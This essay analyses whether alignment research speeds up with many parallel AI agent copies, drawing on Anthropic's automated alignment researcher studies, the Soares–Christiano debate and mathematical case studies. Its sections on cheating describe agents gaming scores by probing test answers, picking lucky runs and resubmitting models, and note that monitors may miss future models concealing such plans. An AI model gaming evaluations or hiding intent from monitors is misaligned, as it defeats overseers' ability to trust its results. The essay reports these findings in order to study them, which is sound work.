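Sharing doesn't always help, however. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents running in parallel achieved a best score 21% higher than a single agent's on one optimisation task, but did no better than a single agent on a task similar to Trammell's, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Letting agents communicate raised the score by a further 13% on one task and slightly lowered it on another. The agents' progress also slowed as their sessions grew longer, with the best score on the first task rising by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Present agents may therefore not meet the formula's assumption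 about speed either, since a faster agent would reach the same plateau sooner.

Agents can learn to work together better. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to act as a small company, in which a chief executive could hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. Every copy received the same reward, based on the group's result. Across 12 benchmarks, these teams scored about the same as one agent that wrote as much text, but finished in about a third of the running time. For a full team of nine, a threefold speedup corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

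The teams helped most on knowledge work that they could divide, and gave no advantage on coding benchmarks. In Trammell's terms, the training was parallelization technology. Without it, the same arrangement lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 benchmarks each.

In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), for example, agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs for AI chips that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those written by agents exploring independently. Specialised roles also did better than sharing alone in all seven comparisons.

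None of these teams had more than nine agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10,000 at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. That shows that a company can put thousands of agents on one problem, but not how much worse 1,000 would have done. An exponent measured on teams of nine or fewer is weak evidence about a team of 10,000, especially if the exponent falls as teams grow. All the experiments also used tasks with a score, which most alignment research lacks.

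### When one success is enough

In 2023 Soares argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. He had noticed that when talented newcomers with a vision for solving alignment joined the field, they usually went in a new direction and did not speed up anyone else's work. In his deliberately crude model, every researcher's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study, so adding researchers with new approaches would not produce a solution any sooner. On this view, the exponent for the people who lead alignment research is close to zero.

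Some readers replied that a new approach might succeed in much less than 30 years. If researchers cannot predict how long each approach will take, trying many gives a good chance that at least one succeeds early, even if the people pursuing them never help each other.

A small change to Soares's model shows the limits of this reply. Suppose that every approach needs at least ten years, then has a constant chance of success each year, so that it takes another 20 years on average. A single approach then takes an average of 30 years. With five independent approaches, the first success comes after an average of 14 years, and with 20 it comes after 11. Even a thousand approaches would still need ten years, because more copies can reduce only the wait beyond that minimum. Shortening the minimum itself requires faster minds.

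Independent attempts can also improve the quality of the best result, by an amount that depends on how quality varies across attempts. The table below shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds when each has a 1% chance, and the average quality of the best attempt in two cases. In both cases, the average quality across all attempts is 100. In the first, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. In the second, it has a heavy tail, where a result twice as good is a quarter as common, so very large successes are rare but not negligible.

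| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success | Best result, bell curve | Best result, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10% | 123 | 284 |
| 100 | 63% | 138 | 887 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 149 | 2,803 |

When the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is only slightly better than the best of 100. When quality has a heavy tail, the best result grows with roughly the square root of the number of attempts, so ten times as many attempts give a result about three times as good. If success is all or nothing, extra attempts help until one success is almost certain, and add almost nothing after that. Leike's hope for the best of 1,000,000 ideas therefore makes most sense if a few alignment ideas are enormously better than the rest.

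These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. If half of the variation in the bell-curve example comes from something all the copies share, such as a blind spot in the model's training, the best of 1,000 attempts is only about as good as the best of 56 independent ones. In the all-or-nothing case, if there is a 50% chance that the model cannot find the answer at all, no number of copies can raise the chance of success above 50%.

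Current models have similar ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study of this "Artificial Hivemind" effect, which found that language models' ideas cluster in a few narrow areas. The survey suggests that this clustering may be built into current models and that adding agents may not fix it. Anthropic's alignment agents also tended to settle on a narrow range of ideas. Assigning roles to agents helps a little. In one system that simulated a community of scientists, ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single agent's. Errors that copies share become more dangerous when the copies judge whether a system is safe.

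Trammell makes the same point about people. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones by training the copies differently. This would make each additional copy more valuable, but it would also make copying less convenient, since someone would have to design and test each variant.

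The gains in the table also depend on identifying the best attempt. In Meta's competitions, a program scored every solution on data that the agents couldn't see. When agents scored their own work instead, the system's rank after 72 hours fell from 76.0 to 56.3, which is lower than that of a single agent scored by the program.

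## Alignment work with a measurable score

Some alignment problems come with an automatic score, as Meta's competitions did. Wen and colleagues call these tasks outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score the result without human judgment. Getting a model to refuse more of the harmful requests in a fixed test set is outcome-gradable, but working out what it would mean for a model to be honest is not.

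Outcome-gradable tasks suit large numbers of copies. An attempt often takes only hours, and an agent can usually start one without waiting for another agent to finish. A program then selects the best attempt, so choosing from 1,000 takes no more human judgement than choosing from ten. Anthropic's two trials of automated alignment researchers, published in April and August 2026, both used such tasks.

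### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People who supervise an AI smarter than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback. Ideally the AI would learn what they meant to teach and not copy their mistakes. In April, Wen and colleagues gave their agents a small version of this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labeled examples, many of them incorrectly, and the agents looked for the best way to train a stronger model on those labels. In the main task, each example was a pair of chatbot replies, and the models had to predict which was better. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion.

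The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's performance, *S* is the strong model's performance after training with the weak labels, and *C* is its performance after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 would then mean the strong model gets 64.6% right, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

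Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The copies cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had several advantages over the researchers. They started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and they could invent new methods, while the researchers had only tuned old ones. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent a total of 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The score of 0.97 probably somewhat overstates how well the methods work.

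People could still understand most of the agents' methods. One method, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the strong model first on the labels that the weak model was most confident about, and then on all of them in smaller steps. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data. Wen and colleagues found the second method alien, but checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have.

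### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

A method that works on one dataset may depend on that dataset's quirks. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were correct and whether computer programs were correct. They changed only the methods' settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and that model was much weaker at code.

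The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported this failure in its headline and wrote that the results had vanished in production.

It is less clear which method failed. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78. That method guesses which weak labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, then corrects them and trains on the result. On the production data, those preferences were too faint for the method to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model to choose. The trial therefore shows that one good method did not transfer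 at the first attempt, but it provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

### Cheating on an objective score

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model's labels.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which AI model had written each program, and which models tended to write correct ones.
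- Some trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next.
- Some changed their prediction for a single test example and resubmitted everything. If the score rose, the new answer was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They caught and disqualified the entries, but when they blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten or fewer in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers used the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest of the three to cheat on.

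More copies make this problem worse, even when every agent is honest. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. The highest-scoring one will look about eight points better than it is. With 1,500 methods, the exaggeration is about ten points. So a developer who picks the winner from many attempts needs to retest it on data the agents have never used.

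### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, drew on these lessons. It gave agents ten familiar faults in small language models to fix, one at a time. Four other agents first surveyed the published research on each fault. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours.

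In each round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper on it. Once a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The agents submitted whole models this time instead of lists of answers, so they could no longer discover the right answers by changing one prediction at a time. They also could not train on a stronger model's answers, which would have been an easy way to copy good behaviour.

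Each fault had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The researchers measured how far the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each test. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which penalises a method for doing badly on any one test. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%, and a method that made no progress on one test would score zero.

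| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
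| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke the fault and another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation.

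Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because work on them is safer to hand over to agents. Bowkis and colleagues had warned that copies of one model may make the same mistakes. If methods are judged by their benchmark scores, a mistake that every agent makes should show up as a low score, as long as the benchmark measures the right thing.

Cheating was also less of a problem than in April. A second monitor read the record of every attempt afterwards and found cheating in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent submitted the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reports as a winner. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it may have missed cheating that the agents would not have recognised as such. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model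 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas in total. The researchers tested each idea as written, and whoever proposed it could not see the result and try again.

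The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. They had very little to beat on three of the faults, because no human idea that passed the study's checks on general ability had scored above zero. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average.

The agents and the people spent similar amounts of time. Five agents working for 6.4 hours do 32 hours of work, while 30 human ideas at up to eight hours each come to about 34 hours per fault. Unlike the people, the agents could test their ideas, and at their average pace they would have tried about 20 methods in those 6.4 hours. Their work was also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour for each agent's use of Claude, compared with $150 an hour for a person. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips used for training.

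Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over human researchers on deception look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, and Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* repeats the figures as a general comparison. The 85% is an average of winning methods, each chosen from more than 100, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, which would put the human one at about 65% to 70%. Both methods shared the same central idea, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. On deception, the agents seem to have gained more from repeated testing than from a better idea.

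Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the work between people and agents. People would build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would then refine them. The researchers also compared 30 teams of agents that started from a human idea with 30 teams that chose their own direction, and found no clear difference.

Clubic also quotes outside researchers who doubt that AI can carry out open-ended research alone. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton co-wrote another August study, in which agents gave up promising directions too early and neglected outside feedback. That study looked at only two papers, and Kapoor and his colleagues acknowledged that its design was partly subjective. Its result is compatible with Anthropic's, since an agent may be good at improving a score and still bad at choosing what to study. Anthropic has released the code for both of its studies,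 so other groups can repeat them.

### What a higher score is worth

Improvement on one benchmark may not carry over to related ones. In a further test, agents worked on prompt injection using a single benchmark. Their method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two related benchmarks they had not used, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the other 12% worse. Someone therefore has to build several good tests before the copies can do useful work. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 of a model's answers by hand before using each benchmark. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing tests that agents cannot exploit.

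Even with several benchmarks, the last gains in score may not make a model much safer. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for two faults and audited four methods for each fault using Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Fault | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | Middle-ranked method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

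The top-scoring methods were little or no safer than the middling ones. The researchers tested only eight methods, so they treat this as an open question. If the pattern holds, then once a few dozen attempts have found a decent method, running 1,000 copies would raise the score but do little to make the model safer.

The winning methods also made the models worse at following instructions, which the score did not measure. This happened for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that the agents improved the benchmarks without degrading the models' capabilities, but its capability check could only detect a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues later changed the abstract to say that the methods "largely" preserve capability, dropped "reliably"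 from the title, and limited the title's claim to "well-characterized" failures.

In two longer runs, teams of 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in larger models. On the larger model, with 72 billion parameters, the agents found their best method after about three and a half days. They then worked for another 80 hours and made 112 more submissions without beating it. That is 960 agent-hours, more than the whole April experiment. Both teams also found methods with higher scores, but the researchers rejected these, mostly because the models had started refusing harmless requests.

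The August study's test on a production model was more successful than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

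The winning data had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure, while Chen and colleagues say that published training recipes use 100 to 1,000 times as much data. The agent worked directly on the ten faults in the audit, and the audit measured nothing else. A released model has to behave well in many other situations, so neither figure means that 2,400 examples could replace the full training.

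Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. They say that some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that faults which appear only over days of work would be much slower to fix. In their view, experts at leading AI companies might also have done better than the 28 researchers.

### Whether copies need different ideas

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a team of copies needs variety. In April, Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example received. The second team got no directions, and its agents soon settled on a few similar approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. Anthropic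 reports that this team reached almost three times the human score, which means just under 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the team with directions.

The agents in August also had ideas similar to each other's. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. But Chen and colleagues found no link between the breadth of a team's ideas and its progress. The range of ideas stayed about the same or narrowed slightly during a run while the scores kept rising. This is weak evidence that variety doesn't matter, because it doesn't show how a more varied team would have done on the same problem.

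An experiment on jailbreaks tested that. Seven teams of five agents started without a human idea, seven started with one shared idea, and seven started with a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but after about 20 methods their attempts were no more varied than those of the other teams. All three groups ended with similar scores, though the teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead.

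Several differences could explain the contrast. The April problem was open, and the first method the agents reached for was mediocre. For most of the August faults, researchers had already published good methods, and the agents had a survey of them, so it did less harm if they all chose the same one. In April the agents also started from vague hints, and Wen and colleagues had found in earlier trials that detailed ideas worked much worse. In August they started from complete proposals. The April comparison also seems to rest on one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference.

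Chen and colleagues also forced the agents to be original by having another model reject any proposal that was not surprising enough. The score improved for sycophancy and stayed about the same for power seeking. In the audits, however, the original method was much safer for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. Variety therefore seems most useful when the method every copy would propose first is a poor one, and a developer may not know in advance whether it is.

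### Copies against speed on scored tasks

Neither study compares running more copies with running faster ones. To do that, researchers would have to keep the total agent-hours the same and change either the number of agents or how fast they think. The August figures still allow a rough estimate of what each would add.

On average, a team of five agents tried about 160 methods in at most 48 hours, so each agent finished a method about every hour and a half. Training took about half an hour of that. Even an agent that could think instantly would have to wait for the training, so extra speed could at most triple its pace. Scoring each model also takes time, which makes the real limit lower. With enough chips, a developer could also triple the number of attempts by running 15 agents instead of five.

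At that upper limit, both teams would make 480 attempts in 48 hours, but their research would differ. Each of the five fast agents would go through 96 rounds, learning from the results of one before starting the next, while each of the 15 ordinary agents would go through only 32.

Some evidence suggests that agents learn from earlier rounds. In one run on sycophancy, the researchers removed the shared forum, so the five agents could not see one another's results. The team closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for a team with the forum. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these two did. A team without internet access even closed 29.4%, more than the team that had everything.

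How agents share results may also matter. In April, Wen and colleagues tried letting agents search a common database, but copying every finding into each agent's own sandbox worked better. The agents could then come across useful results they would not have known to search for. A single fast agent would already have access to all its earlier results.

Other results suggest that a few rounds are enough to reach most of the achievable score. The August teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. They passed the best human idea in 6.4 hours, or about four rounds per agent. If that is typical, scored work of this kind needs only a short chain of dependent steps, and more copies can do most of it.

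Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But training runs can take up to two hours, so a six-hour project might fit only three full-length runs in a row, which is too few if the tenth experiment depends on the first nine.

A simple, direct test would compare the following arrangements, which all use 240 agent-hours, as much as one full August run. The last column assumes that each round still takes an hour and a half.

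| Agents | Calendar time | Attempts | Successive rounds per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 2 days | 160 | 32 |
| 40 | 6 hours | 160 | 4 |

If the 40 agents did as well as the single one, the order of the attempts would hardly matter, and copies could replace speed for this kind of work. If they did much worse, the later attempts must depend on the earlier ones. Researchers could also vary the speed with Anthropic's fast mode, comparing two agents at 2.5 times the usual speed with five ordinary agents over the same two days.

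## Conceptual work and long trains of thought

The agents in Anthropic's August study could start immediately because people had already named each fault and built tests for it. Soares is more worried about an earlier stage of research, when nobody knows which concepts to use or what to test. He thinks this stage needs many years of consecutive thought, which extra copies would not supply.

### Why theory might resist division

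Soares orders alignment research by how close it is to observing what AI systems do. He puts "AI psychologizing" at the end that is easiest to divide, because many people can study an artificial mind at once, using tools for looking inside it, until they understand how it thinks. Developing theories of minds and of optimization, and finding the right concepts for thinking about them, are at the serial end, where each step depends on earlier ones. He places much current work somewhere in between.

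Soares has two reasons for thinking theory is serial. First, he finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without a researcher who retreats for several years to rework the basic concepts. Second, he thinks a field often grows up around subtly wrong concepts, which are replaced only when a new generation learns the field's techniques while still young enough to see the problem differently. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis and quantum physics, and quotes Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. If alignment needs three such rounds, they will be hard to fit into five years, however many people join the field.

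His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a comparative version of the argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), which asks whether a richer world would build "friendly" AI (FAI) before the unfriendly kind. He suspects not, because unfriendly AI "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". Many cobbled-together designs might produce a dangerous AI, so many teams can search for one at once, while a safe AI needs particular insights that build on one another. He puts the odds that this is right between 2:1 and 4:1.

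A commenter on his post, Wei Dai, pointed to a different shortage, that of philosophical talent. He thought that giving an AI the right values was partly a philosophical problem, and that the world has plenty of technical talent to recruit but much less untapped philosophical talent. Copying would help even at human speed, since a project with one excellent philosopher running as software could run a hundred copies.

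### What Einstein and Grothendieck needed

Einstein had the idea that led to general relativity in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. He published the finished equations in November 1915. He was not waiting for an experiment, because astronomers had known since 1859 about the oddity in Mercury's orbit that the theory explained. At 1,000 times human speed, those eight years of work would take about three days.

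But Einstein largely left the problem of gravity aside until 1911, and he did not work on it alone. In 1912 he needed his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to introduce him to the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had begun to develop in the 1850s. The two considered equations close to the correct ones but wrongly rejected them, and Einstein took almost three years to return to them. A colleague who caught that mistake could have saved more than a third of the eight years.

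Grothendieck fits the picture of a lone thinker even less well. He withdrew from the world mostly after he had done the work he is famous for. In the 1960s he ran a busy seminar near Paris, where students developed parts of his programme and Jean Dieudonné helped him write thousands of pages of it. One of Grothendieck's aims was to prove the Weil conjectures, André Weil's 1949 statements about counting the solutions of equations. Grothendieck's new concepts made most of this possible, but his former student Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest conjecture in a 1974 paper. Deligne borrowed an idea from an older and apparently unrelated part of number theory instead of following the route Grothendieck had planned.

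The conjectures therefore took 25 years to prove, the same as one of Soares's long pieces. The proof needed a long effort by one person, many helpers to carry it out and a newcomer to finish it. It also needed tools that other mathematicians invented in the meantime, and much of what looks like waiting in the history of a science is time when other people are working. A fast mind that started alone in 1949 would have had to invent those tools itself, so its 25 subjective years might not have been enough.

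Two famous cases cannot show how often theory needs long solitary thought, especially since Soares chose them to illustrate his point. There is better evidence about his claim that fields need new people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied research fields after 452 eminent life scientists died prematurely. The scientists' former collaborators published less in those fields, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. This supports Planck's view, although the 8% rise is modest, and medicine and biology may be a poor guide to mathematics or alignment.

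A fast emulation can think for a long time, but it does not add new people to a field. It could make that problem worse, because a leading figure running at 1,000x could dominate a field for thousands of subjective years. Developers could respond by copying a promising student who has not yet formed settled views and teaching the copy the latest theory. At 100x, ten subjective years of study and early research would take about five weeks. The copy would still have that one student's aptitudes, so developers who wanted a real change of outlook would need to scan many different people.

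New people also have to learn what their predecessors knew. Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that economic growth without more people lets each researcher do more in a lifetime before an "again ignorant" successor takes over. She concluded that growth should make research less parallel and so help projects that are hard to divide. Her argument applies even more directly to emulations, since a speedup lets each mind do more work before anyone has to replace it. Whether that is good depends on how much of a field's progress comes from keeping experts' knowledge and how much from discarding their mistaken beliefs.

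### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano, later an alignment researcher at OpenAI, disputed the argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He broke it into five claims, including that serial depth is the main reason the theory of safe AI is harder than other AI work. He didn't see how anyone could defend more than even odds for any of the five, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1%.

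He compared the argument to a claim about dams. Suppose the safety of a dam depends on whether its builders understand it before they build it. It would be strange to conclude that adding builders makes them less likely to understand the dam in time, on the grounds that one of them will stumble on a way to build it without understanding it. He thought the important problems in AI might get solved in many other ways. For example, there might be several approaches to building AI, and researchers might have to work out in advance which ones are safe. Extra people could then help by examining more approaches.

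Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough conditions. He admitted the claim about serial depth was the main weak point, but thought the opposite claim, that safe AI would be easier to divide, was even weaker. Neither of them offered a measurement.

Christiano returned to a related question in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*. Wiblin asked what would happen if all AI research, including safety, went 20% faster. Christiano replied that it "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective", because everything would mostly happen sooner. His answer depends on how well safety research can be divided up, which he did not discuss.

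For example, suppose that dangerous AI is 24 years away and alignment needs 22 years. If extra people and computers make both go 20% faster, AI arrives in 20 years and alignment takes a little over 18, so alignment still finishes first. But if alignment consists of a 22-year chain of work that extra people cannot shorten, it finishes two years too late. Faster minds would shorten the chain as well, so Soares's worry applies to adding more minds and much less to speeding them up.

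In the same interview, Christiano considered a world with twice as many AI researchers, half of whom cared about the long term. He thought this would be a good trade, even though it would leave less time to think about alignment. Bensinger (2019), in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, published a transcript of this exchange and disagreed, writing that he would consider faster AI progress across the board bad news.

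A more basic objection is that alignment may not need a deep theory. One reader of Bensinger's post could not think of any grand theory that had been useful in computer security. Widely used encryption relies on factoring large numbers being difficult, which nobody has proved. If alignment is similar, researchers could make AI safe through many separate improvements to the details, and copies could divide that work among themselves. Some of Soares's readers likewise hoped that practical alignment methods might be good enough for each generation of AI, which could then help extend them to the next. Others replied that engineering work is easy to divide among many workers only after someone has worked out what to build, and that alignment has not reached that point. On their view, very large numbers of copies will be useful once it does, but will do little to get it there sooner.

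### Mathematics by crowd

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers tested whether a crowd could do theoretical work together. He invited readers of his blog to help find a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics that others had already proved by advanced methods. He asked them to post small ideas as they had them, instead of going away to work on the problem alone. Gowers and Nielsen (2009), in *Massively collaborative mathematics*, report that 27 people posted about 800 substantive comments in 37 days. By then Gowers thought the group had probably succeeded, and it later published a full proof.

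The Polymath project used at most about 1,000 person-days, or less than three person-years. We can't calculate a speedup from this because it is unclear how long one of the project's best members would have needed alone. The project shows that people can divide at least some theoretical research into contributions of a few paragraphs. But the participants knew that the theorem was true, and Gowers had suggested an approach before they began.

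A later Polymath project is more informative because one person had the new idea and a group did the work that followed. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer, submitted a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers less than 70 million apart. Nobody had proved this for any fixed distance before. Zhang had worked alone and thought about the problem for about three years before he found the crucial idea. Other mathematicians then formed a Polymath group to reduce the distance.

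| Date | Who | Smallest distance proved |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Zhang, alone | 70,000,000 |
| July 2013 | Polymath group | 4,680 |
| November 2013 | James Maynard, alone | 600 |
| April 2014 | Polymath group, using Maynard's method | 246 |

The group reduced Zhang's number by a factor of about 15,000 in two months. It could work quickly because his proof had several parts that members could improve separately. The next new idea came from Maynard, a 26-year-old working independently, although Terence Tao, a leading member of the group, found a similar method at about the same time. The group then improved on Maynard's result as well.

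This fits Soares's ordering fairly well. A crowd was very good at improving a proof, and each new idea came from someone working mostly alone. Zhang's age is harder to square with the claim that new ideas need youth. The case also doesn't show that the first step had to take three years. Many other mathematicians had tried the problem, and a thousand copies of Zhang with slightly different starting points might have included one who found the idea in a year.

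In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) looked for a similar pattern across more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how often later work cited a paper but not the research that paper built on, which suggests that the paper had replaced its predecessors. Small teams scored higher on this measure, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. However, citations are a rough guide to new concepts, and large teams may choose different problems. The study also didn't measure how long people spent thinking.

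### Proposals for dividing theory

Some people who accept Soares's argument have looked for ways around it. In one online discussion, participants suggested relieving the best theorists of everything except thinking. Assistants would cook and mow the lawn, and experts would be on call to explain any subject the theorists needed to learn. If a theorist now spends half of each working day on things that others could do, delegating them could at most double the theorist's speed. Fast AI assistants could provide the tutoring today, without doing any of the theoretical work.

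Another participant proposed 100 or 1,000 small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that 1% would make progress. More teams would give more chances of success, but would not shorten the minimum time the work takes. The participant also estimated from experience in academia that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would share an outlook on a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive.

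If so, the number of possible pairs matters a lot. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, which would probably include no good match. Fifty researchers form 1,225 pairs, which would include between one and six good matches. Emulations could try all these pairs quickly, because copies of the same person could work with every possible partner at once. Two identical copies would share an outlook, but each would be less likely to supply an idea the other lacked.

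### How long an agent can stay on one problem

A faster mind can do years of thinking in less calendar time. To get a result that takes ten years of continuous thought, it also has to keep a project going for ten subjective years. We assume an emulation can do this because it copies a person who could, as long as it does not drift from the original. Researchers have to measure an AI agent's ability to do it.

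The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The agent may take only minutes or much longer, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the agent can keep working.

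METR extended its tests in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

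If a working year has 50 weeks of 40 hours, one of Soares's 25-year pieces is 1,250 times as long as a week. That is just over ten doublings, which would take about three years at the present rate. A five-year piece would be within reach in less than two and a half years. But nobody can time experts on a 25-year task to check the trend, and even the longest of METR's new tasks rely on estimates of how long people would take.

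The kind of task matters more than its length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks from the update that needed judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble conceptual alignment work more closely than writing software does. The article explains that developers can easily train models on problems whose answers a program can check, but not on choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to appear.

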